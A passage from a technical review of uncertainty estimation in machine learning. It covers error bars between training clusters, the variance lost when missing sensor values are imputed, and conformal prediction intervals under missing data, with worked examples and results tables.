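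Linearised Laplace has limits too. With ReLU units, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on, and so do the error bars, so the researchers used tanh. The method also accounts for only small changes around one solution. If the gradient at a gap input is a weighted sum of the gradients at the training inputs, the data determine the linear model's prediction there, and the epistemic term nearly vanishes when noise is low.

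The computing time and memory required depend mainly on the number of weights. Computing the gradients takes one backward pass per training example, and inverting $A$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. A network with 14 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units has 801 weights and biases. A second hidden layer of the same size raises this to 3,351 and makes the inversion take about 73 times as long. For a million weights, $A$ would have a trillion entries, so large networks need a simplified version of the matrix.

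Good error bars in a gap do not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. On UCI regression datasets, *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) found that a Laplace network predicted more accurately than the paper's proposed kernel method, but the network's intervals had less reliable coverage.

A poor method of calculating predictions can narrow the error bars even when the distribution over the weights is suitable. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) trained one small network on 30 points, with none between −1 and 1, and calculated its predictive distribution in several ways. Two existing methods that avoid sampling, DVI and CovProp, gave too little uncertainty in the gap. The proposed method, CF-VI, agreed with direct sampling from the same trained network. This comparison isolates the error in the final calculation, but it doesn't test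 whether the network's distribution over weights was right.

### Choosing which naval points to label

The active-learning study on Naval also covered dropout and deeper networks. Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because they had already seen uncertainty-based selection fail on it, so the study can explain the failure but is not evidence of how common it is. The table gives the test error after 50 added points, averaged over 20 runs.

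| Method and choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, by uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, at random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field inference, by uncertainty | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field inference, at random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, by uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
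| Monte Carlo dropout, at random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

When trained on randomly chosen points, the mean-field network with one hidden layer was nearly as accurate as the Gaussian process, so it predicted adequately when it had suitable data.

The positions of the clusters explain why the mean-field network did so much worse with points it chose itself. After centring, the points in each cluster lie at roughly the same distance from the origin, and clusters near the origin lie, in a sense, between the others. The mean-field network missed the clusters near the origin and chose too many points from the outer ones. The Gaussian process took points from the corners of every cluster.

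Dropout failed for a different reason. Its uncertainty did not fall at clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept returning to them. It sometimes chose points near the origin, even though its variance is convex, perhaps because the variance was lowest elsewhere.

With more layers, uncertainty-based selection did less harm to mean-field networks, though partly because random selection worked less well. With four layers, the two selection methods gave almost the same error. Uncertainty-based selection reduced error by at most about 10 per cent for either approximation, for dropout with three layers, whereas it reduced the Gaussian process's error by about two-thirds or more at every depth.

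### Inference over functions

Another approach specifies directly how uncertain the function should be at each input, whereas linearised Laplace starts from a distribution over weights. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic, 2022) uses a Gaussian process as the prior and approximates the posterior with another Gaussian distribution over functions. In the main version, a neural network supplies the mean and a kernel the variance.

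Their training objective, like the evidence lower bound, combines the fit to the data with a penalty for moving away from the prior. The evidence lower bound uses the KL divergence as this penalty, but the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is often infinite, so they used the Wasserstein distance instead. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it has an explicit formula for Gaussians.

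The variance of the function is

$$r(x,x)=k(x,x)-k_Z(x)^{\top}K_Z^{-1}k_Z(x)+k_Z(x)^{\top}S\,k_Z(x)$$

Here $Z$ is a small set of *inducing points* drawn from the training inputs, $k_Z(x)$ lists the prior covariances between $x$ and those points, and $K_Z$ holds the covariances among them. The first two terms are the Gaussian-process formula from the worked example, with inducing points in place of observations. The last term uses a matrix $S$, adjusted during training, to add back the uncertainty that remains at the inducing points. Far from all inducing points, $k_Z(x)$ approaches zero and the variance returns to its prior value.

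With inducing points at −1 and +1 and $S=0$, the standard deviation at 0 is again 0.98, 0.59 and 0.17 for length scales of 0.5, 1 and 2. Wild and colleagues ran their method on the two-cluster problem where mean-field inference and dropout had failed, and the error bars widened between the clusters. But this widening follows from the formula. The training objective estimates the Wasserstein distance only at training inputs, so uncertainty in the gap does not affect the objective.

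The variance formula also doesn't include the network that makes the prediction, so the kernel must suit that network. Wild and colleagues give the example of a periodic kernel combined with an ordinary network. If the period is 1 and there are inducing points at −1 and +1, the kernel treats 0 as equivalent to both, so the error bar at 0 is as narrow as at the data. But the network isn't periodic, so its prediction at 0 can be badly wrong.

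Tuning error bars on a random validation sample can also distort them in the gap. The researchers used such a sample to choose a factor between 0 and 1, then multiplied all predictive variances by it. A factor of 0.25 would halve the error bars both in the gap and at the clusters. Their method had the best negative log-likelihood on four of nine UCI datasets, but those tests used random splits.

Inducing points reduce the computation required. Exact inference in a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, whereas this method mainly needs to invert a matrix with one row per inducing point. For regression, the researchers set the number of inducing points to between half and twice the square root of the number of observations, or roughly 55 to 220 for the naval dataset. Inverting the matrix can still be numerically unstable.

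Wild, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space*, removed the restriction to Gaussian posteriors. Their algorithm represents the function with $M$ components and samples from their posterior. Drawing $J$ samples takes computation proportional to $M^3+JM^2$. They proved that, for a class of well-behaved likelihoods, the result is close to the best approximation that uses those components. With Gaussian noise, as in ordinary regression, the algorithm targets the same distribution as the standard sparse approximation to a Gaussian process, so its error bars in a gap are no better, and the user must still choose the kernel.

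### What these methods assume about distance

A squared-exponential kernel measures similarity by the straight-line distance between inputs. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used this kernel for the fixed random functions in their ensembles, but they recommend it only when that distance is meaningful.

Euclidean distance may be a poor measure of similarity for time series. A window with a spike in second place, (0, 1, 0, 0), is about 1.41 away from a window with the same spike one step later, (0, 0, 1, 0), but only 1 away from a flat window, (0, 0, 0, 0). The kernel therefore treats a delayed spike as less similar to the original than no spike at all. Images raise the same difficulty. Wild and colleagues trained their method on CIFAR-10 and used its uncertainty to detect pictures of house numbers. It scored 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, while an ordinary network scored 0.81. They suggest that a kernel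 designed for images might work better.

*Distance-aware output layers* measure distance between learned features instead of raw inputs. A network turns the input into features, and a Gaussian process predicts from them. This can fail through *feature collapse*, in which the network gives unrelated inputs the same features as the training points. If 0 has the same features as −1, no output layer can give 0 a wider error bar.

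The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, is designed to prevent this. It limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and it uses residual blocks, which add a correction $h(z)$ to their input $z$. If $h$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c<1$, then

$$\big\lVert (z+h(z))-(z'+h(z'))\big\rVert\ge(1-c)\,\lVert z-z'\rVert$$

Two different inputs therefore still have different features. The guarantee weakens with depth. With $c=0.5$, four blocks could still shrink a distance to a sixteenth of its original size. The guarantee also preserves distances between the original inputs, so it cannot correct an unsuitable measure of distance.

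### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Real datasets don't reveal how large the epistemic uncertainty should be. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, solved this by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating new outcomes. They drew a function from a known prior, added known noise and then conditioned the same prior on the training sample. This gave a reference posterior with mean $m(x)$ and variance $\sigma_f^2(x)$. For a model that predicts $\hat a(x)$, they defined the correct epistemic uncertainty as

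$$\sigma_f^2(x)+\big(\hat a(x)-m(x)\big)^2$$

The second term counts the model's own avoidable error, which the spread of its predictions may not reflect.

The benchmark has 312 settings, which combine the 13 datasets with three kinds of prior, four noise patterns and two arrangements of the training data. The researchers ran 17 methods ten times on each setting and scored each method by the rank correlation between its reported uncertainty and the correct uncertainty. Scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and two methods based on Gaussian processes, SNGP and the variational latent Gaussian process, did best. Rank correlation measures how well a method orders inputs by uncertainty, but it would not change if every error bar were ten times too narrow.

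The benchmark tests extrapolation rather than prediction in the gaps between clusters. In half the settings, the researchers withheld the fifth of the inputs furthest from the centre of the data. Withholding the innermost fifth would come closer to a gap test, because any gap between two equal clusters lies near the centre. The difference matters because, as the mean-field theorem showed, error bars can grow outside the data and still be too narrow between clusters.

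The results support the feature-collapse account. SNGP scored 0.65, while deep kernel learning, which also places a Gaussian process on learned features but does not constrain them, scored 0.38. The two methods differ in other ways, so Wizgall and colleagues added spectral normalisation to eight other neural-network methods. Scores rose by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, including Laplace methods. A stronger penalty on the weights gave at most half that gain. Ensembles and dropout, which measure disagreement between networks, did not improve.

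A further experiment shows where distance-aware methods fail. It used the epistemic uncertainty of models trained on white wines to detect red ones.

| Method | Score, all wines | Score, wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Distance from the training data alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |

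Most red wines lie far from the white ones, so distance alone is enough to detect them. Among red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, SNGP and the latent Gaussian process did little better than chance at detecting the red ones. The red wines still had unusual combinations of features, and a classifier trained to tell the two apart scored 0.954. Ensembles did best of the 17 methods because their members disagreed more on red wines. An input in a gap between clusters can pose the same problem if its distance from the training data is typical but its combination of values is new.

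### Bayesian encoders for time series

Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, used another way of bringing back the correlations that mean-field inference discards. They trained *encoders*, networks that turn a window of a time series into features for later use in forecasting. Each weight matrix is a product $W=AB^{\top}$ of two narrow matrices whose entries are independent Gaussians. Two weights in the same row of $W$ share a row of $A$, so they vary together. With a single column in each factor, their covariance is

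$$\operatorname{Cov}[W_{ij},W_{il}]=\operatorname{Var}[A_i]\,\mathbb E[B_j]\,\mathbb E[B_l]$$

Farquhar and colleagues found this effect when multiplying successive layers, but here it occurs within one layer. The factorisation also saves space, since a 100 by 100 matrix needs 20,000 numbers under mean-field inference but only 4,000 with factors ten columns wide.

The researchers trained 17 encoders on recordings of sound, human motion, torque and transformer temperature, then used them to forecast seven other datasets. The table gives averages over those seven datasets for intervals with a nominal coverage of 90 per cent.

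| Method | Mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised weights | 0.390 | 0.814 | 90.5% | 1.77 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.443 | 0.899 | 92.3% | 2.10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.389 | 0.817 | 87.8% | 1.65 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.397 | 0.881 | 84.6% | 1.52 |

The mean-field intervals were the widest, with coverage above the nominal level, while the ensemble's were the narrowest, with coverage below it. The factorised model came closest to nominal coverage but barely differed from dropout in accuracy or likelihood. Toure and colleagues describe the calibration gains as modest and consider reduced storage the main advantage. Because the intervals also include a learned noise term, good coverage doesn't show that the epistemic uncertainty is estimated correctly.

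The researchers separately compared each encoder's uncertainty on a new dataset with its uncertainty on its own training data. The ratio of the first to the second generally rose as the datasets became less alike in their averages, spread and autocorrelation. It levelled off for large differences, especially in the encoders trained on sound, so it could not distinguish distant datasets from very distant ones. The ratio still helped in choosing encoders. When the researchers used it to pick three encoders for each new dataset, the intervals covered 89.0 per cent of outcomes, against 82.3 per cent when they picked by dataset similarity.

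These experiments test models on a different dataset, but they don't ensure that the new windows fall between clusters of training windows. A gap split for a forecaster would train on the calm and turbulent windows and hold out those in between.

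## How filling in a missing value can move an input into a gap

A model can receive an input from a gap even if no real reading falls there. When a sensor fails, the software that feeds the model still has to supply a number. According to *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026), the standard fallback is a statistic of the training data, typically the sensor's mean. If the sensor's readings form two clusters, the mean lies between them.

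### The variance that a single estimate removes

Let $x_{\text{obs}}$ be the observed part of an input and $x_{\text{mis}}$ the missing part. The correct predictive distribution averages over the values that the missing part could take, weighted by their probability given the observed part:

$$p(y\mid x_{\text{obs}})=\int p(y\mid x_{\text{obs}},x_{\text{mis}})\,p(x_{\text{mis}}\mid x_{\text{obs}})\,dx_{\text{mis}}$$

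The usual shortcut inserts a single estimate $\hat x$ and predicts with $p(y\mid x_{\text{obs}},\hat x)$, as if someone had measured $\hat x$. The law of total variance shows what this leaves out. If the function is known, so that there is no epistemic uncertainty,

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x_{\text{obs}})=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x_{\text{obs}},x_{\text{mis}})\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[y\mid x_{\text{obs}},x_{\text{mis}}]\big)}_{\text{missing-value}}$$

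The outer average and outer variance run over the possible missing values. With a single inserted value, only the noise at $\hat x$ remains.

The linear formula given earlier is a special case, because inserting the conditional mean into a linear function at least gives the right average prediction. If the function is curved, that prediction can be wrong too.

### A sensor with two states

Suppose a sensor reads near −1 or near +1 with equal chance. The outcome is near 0 when the reading is near −1 and near 10 when the reading is near +1, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The sensor is the only input, and it is equally likely to fail in either state.

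If the reading is missing, the outcome has a mean of 5. The missing-value variance is 25, because each state's average outcome is 5 away from that mean. The noise adds 0.25, so the true standard deviation is $\sqrt{25.25}\approx5.02$.

Mean imputation replaces the missing value with 0, where the model has no training data. A model that joins the two clusters with a straight line predicts $5+5x$, which is 5 at this input. If the model has no in-between uncertainty, its 95 per cent interval reflects only the noise and runs from about 4 to 6. Real outcomes lie near 0 or 10, and fewer than one in a quadrillion would fall inside that interval.

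More generally, if the sensor is in the +1 state with probability $q$, the variance is $100q(1-q)+0.25$. With an 80 per cent chance of +1, mean imputation inserts 0.6, which is still in the gap but closer to the cluster at +1.

| | Equal chance | 80 per cent chance of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 5 | 8 |
| True standard deviation | 5.02 | 4.03 |
| Value inserted | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model's prediction | 5 | 8 |
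| Model's standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model's 95 per cent interval | 4.0 to 6.0 | 7.0 to 9.0 |
| Outcomes inside the interval | almost none | 1.7 per cent |

The average prediction is correct in both columns, so a check for bias would miss the problem, but it shows up in the negative log-likelihood. When the two states are equally likely, losing the reading raises the model's average negative log-likelihood by 50 nats. The correct predictive distribution has narrow peaks at 0 and 10, and its average rises by only 0.69 nats, which comes from not knowing which state the sensor is in.

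### Why in-between uncertainty gives the wrong warning

A model with in-between uncertainty would give wider error bars at 0, and a user might then distrust the prediction. But those error bars measure the model's uncertainty about the function at a reading of 0. The actual reading is near −1 or +1, where the model has learned the function well.

The width of the error bars therefore depends on the length scale, which has no effect on the uncertainty caused by the missing value. If the Gaussian process from the first worked example had a prior standard deviation of 5, its standard deviation at 0 would be about 4.9, 3.0 and 0.9 for length scales of 0.5, 1 and 2. The missing-value standard deviation is 5 in all three cases, because it depends only on the function's values at −1 and +1.

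Suppose engineers produce genuine readings of 0 on a test bench and find outcomes near 5. The epistemic uncertainty at 0 disappears, and "5 plus or minus 1" becomes the correct prediction for a genuine reading of 0, but it is still badly wrong when the 0 comes from a failed sensor.

In-between uncertainty can also be misleadingly high when the missing value is almost certain. Suppose two sensors always agree, and all training points lie near (−1, −1) or (+1, +1). If one sensor reads +1 and the other fails, the missing reading must be near +1. But mean imputation fills in 0, which gives the input (+1, 0). This input is away from both clusters, so a model with good in-between uncertainty would widen its error bars.

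The model can understate the variance even without a gap. If the sensor's readings were spread evenly between −1 and +1 and the outcome followed the same straight line, the training data would cover 0 well. With the reading missing, the true standard deviation would be about 2.9, but the model's predicted standard deviation would still be 0.5.

### Drawing several values instead of one

One alternative to the mean is a random draw from the values the sensor could have shown. This puts the input in a cluster instead of the gap, but a single draw still gives error bars that are too narrow. In the example with two equally likely states, the draw matches the true state half the time, so the 95 per cent interval covers only about 47.5 per cent of outcomes.

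*Multiple imputation* draws the missing values several times, runs the model on each completed input and combines the predictions. The variance between the predictions estimates the missing-value term, and the average of the reported noise variances estimates the aleatoric term. *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data* (2026) applies this to solar power. Its forecasting model takes the past 24 power values, and any missing ones are drawn from an estimated distribution of power given the amount of sunlight. The method fills in the training data the same way, so each round has its own completed training set.

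The number of draws matters when one state is much more likely than the other. If +1 has an 80 per cent chance, five draws all give +1 about a third of the time, which makes the missing-value term zero again. With 20 draws, this happens about 1 per cent of the time.

The draws must also come from the right distribution. A common method, multiple imputation by chained equations, repeatedly predicts each variable from the others. *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* (2026) notes that this method accounts for uncertainty correctly when values are *missing at random*, meaning that whether a value is missing depends only on observed data. But the method ignores the order of time steps, so its reconstructions of a time series are not smooth.

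An accurate imputation method may still produce poor random draws of the missing value. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hossain, 2025) compared six imputation methods and found that those that reconstructed values accurately did not necessarily give reliable uncertainty estimates. For the two-state sensor, always guessing 0 gives a mean squared error of 1, while drawing −1 or +1 at random gives 2. Choosing an imputation method by squared error therefore favours 0, which lies in the gap.

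Another option is to tell the model how much to trust each estimate. *NANO* (2026) does this for tabular data, with a confidence score for every value. When the researchers marked all the available estimates as fully trustworthy instead of using calibrated scores, the root-mean-square prediction error rose by a median of 124 per cent.

### When the training data also have missing values

So far, all the training inputs have been complete. Now suppose that 10 per cent of the training readings are missing, and that the software replaces these with 0 too. Then 0 is no longer in a gap, because the training data contain many inputs at 0, half with outcomes near 0 and half with outcomes near 10. A model whose noise estimate can vary with the input can learn the correct mean of 5 and standard deviation of 5.02.

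A model with a single noise level for all inputs would learn a standard deviation of about 1.66, which is more than three times too wide for working sensors and three times too narrow for failed ones.

The model may also need the mask, since an inserted 0 looks the same as a measured 0. If half the zeros in the training data were measured and had outcomes near 5, the standard deviation at 0 would be about 3.6, which is wrong for both measured and inserted zeros. Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Missing Indicator Method* that imputation alone does not encode which values are missing, and they add the mask to the model's inputs.

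Training with missing inputs also helps with real sensors. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) tested replacing a failed sensor's signal with its training mean. This made most models' predictions worse, but it hardly changed the average prediction quality of a model trained to work with any one sensor missing.

The failure in the two-state example therefore requires missing values of a kind that rarely or never occurred in the training data. This is common. According to *Merlin* (2025), sensors usually work properly early in a deployment and start to fail later, so researchers generally assume that the training data are complete.

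The pattern of missing values can also change after training. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024) call this a *missingness shift* in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*. If the two-state sensor fails equally often in both states during training, the model learns to predict 5 with a standard deviation of 5.02 for a missing reading. If 80 per cent of missing readings later come from the +1 state, the correct prediction becomes 8 with a standard deviation of 4.03.

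Users may not notice the problem, because outages can affect few forecasts and also remove the outcomes needed to check them. Huang and Chang (2026) found in *When Sensors Fail* that coverage could be acceptable overall but poor during outages. On METR-LA, a set of road-traffic measurements, only 7.6 per cent of the forecasts issued during long outages could be checked against an observed outcome. Of their 30 main audits of coverage during outages, 26 were inconclusive and the other four had no usable outcomes.

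### Would the missing value change the prediction?

Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Value Uncertainty*, study a practical version of the problem, in which an operator must decide whether to act now or first collect the missing values. They consider classifiers trained on complete data. Let $\pi(x)$ be the class probabilities for a complete input. For an incomplete input, missing-value uncertainty is the distribution of these probabilities over the possible missing values. Burnett and colleagues summarise it with two numbers:

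$$c_{\text{soft}}=\max_j\,\mathbb E\big[\pi_j(x)\mid x_{\text{obs}}\big],\qquad c_{\text{hard}}=\max_j\,\Pr\big(\text{class } j \text{ is the most probable}\mid x_{\text{obs}}\big)$$

*Soft confidence* is the probability that the predicted class is correct. *Hard confidence* is meant to be the probability that the prediction will stay the same once the missing values are known.

Suppose a model uses the two-state sensor to predict a fault, which has a probability of 0.95 at +1 and 0.05 at −1. If the reading is missing and has an 80 per cent chance of being +1, soft confidence is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.05=0.77$ and hard confidence is 0.80. If the fault instead had a probability of 0.77 in both states, soft confidence would still be 0.77, but hard confidence would be 1 and repairing the sensor would not change the prediction. Filling in a single value and taking the model's output at face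 value always gives a hard confidence of 1.

#### Estimating the distribution directly

Multiple imputation can estimate hard confidence, but realistic draws of missing image regions take a lot of computation. Burnett and colleagues' *direct estimator* avoids them by training two networks:

1. An ordinary classifier learns from complete inputs.
2. The researchers hide part of each training input. A second network receives the visible part and the mask, and learns to predict the distribution of the first network's output for the complete input.

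Many training inputs have similar visible parts but different hidden parts, so the first network's outputs for them vary. The second network learns this variation by maximising the probability it gives to each output. Burnett and colleagues prove that, with unlimited flexibility and perfect training, the second network recovers the true uncertainty due to missing values. In practice, they use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over class probabilities, which may not fit the shape of the true distribution.

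To test hard confidence, they hide values in complete inputs, make a prediction and then reveal the values. They sort the inputs into ten bins by hard confidence. The *missing value calibration error* is the average difference between hard confidence and the share of predictions that stay the same after the values are revealed, weighted by bin size. If hard confidence is 0.9 in a bin but only 70 per cent of the predictions stay the same, that bin adds 0.2 times its share of the inputs to the error.

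This measure has a flaw when the two kinds of confidence are highest for different classes. Suppose a fault has a probability of 0.51 under 60 per cent of the possible missing values and 0 under the rest. Its average probability is 0.31, so the model predicts no fault, and that prediction holds for 40 per cent of the possible values. But hard confidence is 0.6, because "fault" is the more probable class for the other 60 per cent. Even a perfect model would have a calibration error of 0.2, because Burnett and colleagues compare hard confidence with how often the prediction based on average probabilities holds.

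#### What the experiments found

In the main comparison, Burnett and colleagues used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and maps of unit positions from the game StarCraft. They divided each image into 16 squares and removed each square with 50 per cent probability. The classifiers "trained with masks" had seen images with missing squares during training. The fixed rule for spread uses half the largest possible variance for every input.

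| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST calibration error | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error | StarCraft accuracy | StarCraft calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation, no spread | 58.7% | 0.412 | 32.1% | 0.647 | 70.5% | 0.223 |
| Trained with masks, no spread | 96.9% | 0.030 | 74.7% | 0.160 | 71.3% | 0.128 |
| Trained with masks, fixed rule for spread | 96.9% | 0.003 | 74.7% | 0.080 | 71.2% | 0.081 |
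| Direct estimator | 92.7% | 0.074 | 72.3% | 0.046 | 78.5% | 0.020 |

The methods with no spread have a hard confidence of 1 for every image, so their calibration error is the share of predictions that changed when the missing squares were revealed. With mean imputation, the error was 65 per cent on CIFAR-10. Training with masks reduced it to 16 per cent, which supports the argument that the failure depends on missing values being new to the model. The direct estimator had the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10 and StarCraft but did worse than the simple rule on MNIST, where the visible squares usually determine the digit.

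A second experiment used photographs of faces with the top or bottom half hidden. For detecting a smile, mean imputation had an accuracy of 70.5 per cent and a calibration error of 0.263. Averaging 30 realistic completions from an image generator gave an accuracy of 86.4 per cent and an error of 0.016, but took about 5,465 seconds for one image. The direct estimator took 0.9 seconds, with an accuracy of 77.1 per cent and an error of 0.071. For detecting blond hair, its accuracy was much closer to the generator's, at 93.0 per cent against 93.2.

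Burnett and colleagues also tested a missingness shift on the StarCraft maps. When the test masks mostly hid regions that contained units, the calibration error was 0.053 for a model trained with similar masks, 0.086 for one trained with completely random masks, and 0.136 for one trained with masks that mostly hid empty regions. They recommend random masks when nobody knows which values will be missing.

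These experiments measure the lost missing-value term, whether or not the altered input falls in a gap between clusters of training images. None of them shows that the images with inserted averages fell in such a gap.

### Simulated and real missing steps in time series

*Monte Carlo Temporal Dropout* applies Monte Carlo dropout to the time steps of the input instead of the network's units. In *An Analysis of Temporal Dropout in Earth Observation Time Series*, Miranda, Mena and Dengel (2025) replace randomly chosen steps with zeros during both training and prediction. They run the network 20 times with different steps removed and measure uncertainty by the spread of the predictions. In one version they fix the dropout rate at 0.3, and in another the network learns it.

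This spread measures how much the prediction would change if more values were lost, not what the lost values might have been, so it differs from the missing-value uncertainty defined above. In the two-state example, suppose the sensor works and reads +1. Dropping the reading 30 per cent of the time gives a mixture of predictions of 10 and 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. If the sensor has failed and the input is already 0, dropping it again changes nothing and the spread is zero. The method therefore gives a larger uncertainty when the reading is known than when it is missing, unless a separate noise estimate corrects this.

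The researchers tested the method on satellite and weather data for Swiss crop yields, the moisture of vegetation in the western United States, and air pollution in five Chinese cities. The version with a learned dropout rate predicted crop yields and pollution slightly better than ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, explaining 77 per cent of the variance in pollution against 74 per cent. But its calibration error was higher on all three datasets, at 2.23 against 2.21 for crop yields, 3.41 against 2.43 for vegetation moisture, and 2.15 against 1.17 for pollution. On the pollution data, the learned rate approached zero, which removes most of the spread in the predictions. Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that none of the test series had genuinely missing values.

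An earlier method is designed to represent what the missing values might have been. *Probabilistic Imputation for Time-series Classification with Missing Data* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trains a generative model to fill in a series in several plausible ways and a classifier to predict from the completed versions. The final prediction is a weighted average that gives more weight to completions if the generative model also explains the observed values well.

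Training the generative model and the classifier together may not teach the generative model to produce realistic values, because the classifier can often do well even if every missing value is filled in with zero. Kim and colleagues therefore hid some observed values from the classifier during training, which made it rely more on the generated ones.

Tests of the method used two sets of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and PhysioNet 2012. The ranking score in the table is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one.

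| Method | MIMIC-III ranking | MIMIC-III calibration error | PhysioNet ranking | PhysioNet calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.844 | 0.240 | 0.853 | 0.194 |
| Single imputation with mask and time between readings | 0.824 | 0.197 | 0.819 | 0.145 |
| Sampled imputations | 0.860 | 0.197 | 0.874 | 0.154 |
| Sampled imputations, no values hidden in training | 0.849 | 0.232 | 0.866 | 0.119 |

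Sampling gave better rankings and lower calibration error than mean imputation. But a model using a single imputation was about as well calibrated as one using sampling when it also received the mask and the time between readings. This fits the earlier argument, because all the models had trained on records with the same kinds of missing values. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, since the methods used different network architectures. On PhysioNet, the calibration errors of the last three methods varied by about 0.04 to 0.06 between runs, so their order is uncertain.

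### Pretrained forecasters with values removed

Forecasting models trained on large collections of series can now predict a new series without further training, and many accept missing values directly. In *TS-ICL*, Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia (2026) compared their model of the same name with Chronos-2, a widely used forecaster, on 100 tasks with part of the history removed. TS-ICL takes pairs of times and values, so missing values can be left out instead of filled in. With half the history missing, TS-ICL's average error rose by 11 per cent and Chronos-2's by 50 per cent. With 70 per cent missing, Chronos-2 did slightly worse than a simple rule that had the full history and repeated the value from one season earlier.

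In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 12 forecasting tasks with Chronos-2, TiRex and their own model, t0-alpha. They removed either scattered points or continuous blocks and measured the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which compares the whole predictive distribution with the outcome. For a missing value, t0-alpha receives a zero along with the mask, and its training included series with whole stretches blanked out. The table gives each model's score relative to its own score on the full history, where higher is worse.

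| Model | Scattered, 50% missing | Scattered, 75% missing | Blocks, 50% missing | Blocks, 75% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| TiRex | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

Scattered missing points did more damage than missing blocks, which surprised the researchers. t0-alpha processes a series in patches of 32 steps. Scattered missing points affect every patch, while missing blocks leave most patches complete.

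Chronos-2 lost much less accuracy in the t0 test than in the TS-ICL test, but the two tests were designed differently. Meyer and colleagues let Chronos-2 forecast related series together, so values present in one series could compensate for values missing from another. Le Naour and colleagues gave it one series at a time. They also averaged the results across tasks with an arithmetic mean, which a few very bad results can dominate, whereas the t0 test used a geometric mean.

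Neither comparison shows whether the error bars widened enough. Le Naour and colleagues measured only the error of a single predicted value. CRPS depends on the error bars, but only weakly. For Gaussian errors, a ratio of 1.31 could mean that the errors grew by 31 per cent and the error bars correctly widened by the same amount, or that the errors stayed the same while the error bars became about nine times too narrow. Even replacing a calibrated forecast with a single value, with no error bars, raises CRPS by only 41 per cent. On the full histories of the same 12 tasks, nominal 80 per cent intervals contained 79.8 per cent of outcomes for t0-alpha, 79.4 per cent for TiRex and 74.4 per cent for Chronos-2.

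## Prediction intervals that account for which values are missing

Conformal prediction corrects a model's intervals using outcomes held out from training. It works with any model and any error distribution. But it guarantees coverage only on average over all cases, and coverage for incomplete inputs can be far below that average.

### How split conformal prediction works

The *split* version divides the data into a training set and a calibration set, and then takes four steps:

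1. Fit a model $\hat\mu$ to the training set.
2. Give each of the $n$ calibration cases a score for how badly the model predicted it, such as the absolute error $|y-\hat\mu(x)|$.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage. Call this score $\hat q$.
4. For a new input, report the interval $\hat\mu(x)\pm\hat q$.

With 99 calibration cases and a desired coverage of 95 per cent, $\hat q$ is the 95th smallest score. When a new case's score is ranked together with these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it is at most $\hat q$ with probability 95 per cent. This argument requires only that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the required rank is higher than $n$, and only an infinite interval guarantees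 95 per cent coverage.

A common variant, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a model that predicts a lower and an upper limit for each input. The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer limit, counted as negative if the outcome falls between the limits. Calibration then moves both limits outward or inward by the same amount for every input.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that the coverage guarantee still holds after imputation. If the imputation method treats calibration cases and new cases alike, the completed cases are still exchangeable. The intervals then keep their average coverage, regardless of why values are missing or how crude the imputed values are.

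This doesn't guarantee coverage for the incomplete cases. For the two-state sensor in the previous section, the model predicts 5 when the reading is missing, although the outcome is near 0 or 10. If the sensor fails in 4 per cent of cases, an interval of about ±1.28 around each prediction covers 95 per cent of outcomes on average but misses every outcome from a failed sensor.

### How much wider the intervals should be

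Zaffran and colleagues calculated the *oracle interval*, which is the shortest valid interval for someone who knows the true model, the observed inputs and the mask. For a linear outcome with Gaussian inputs, its length is

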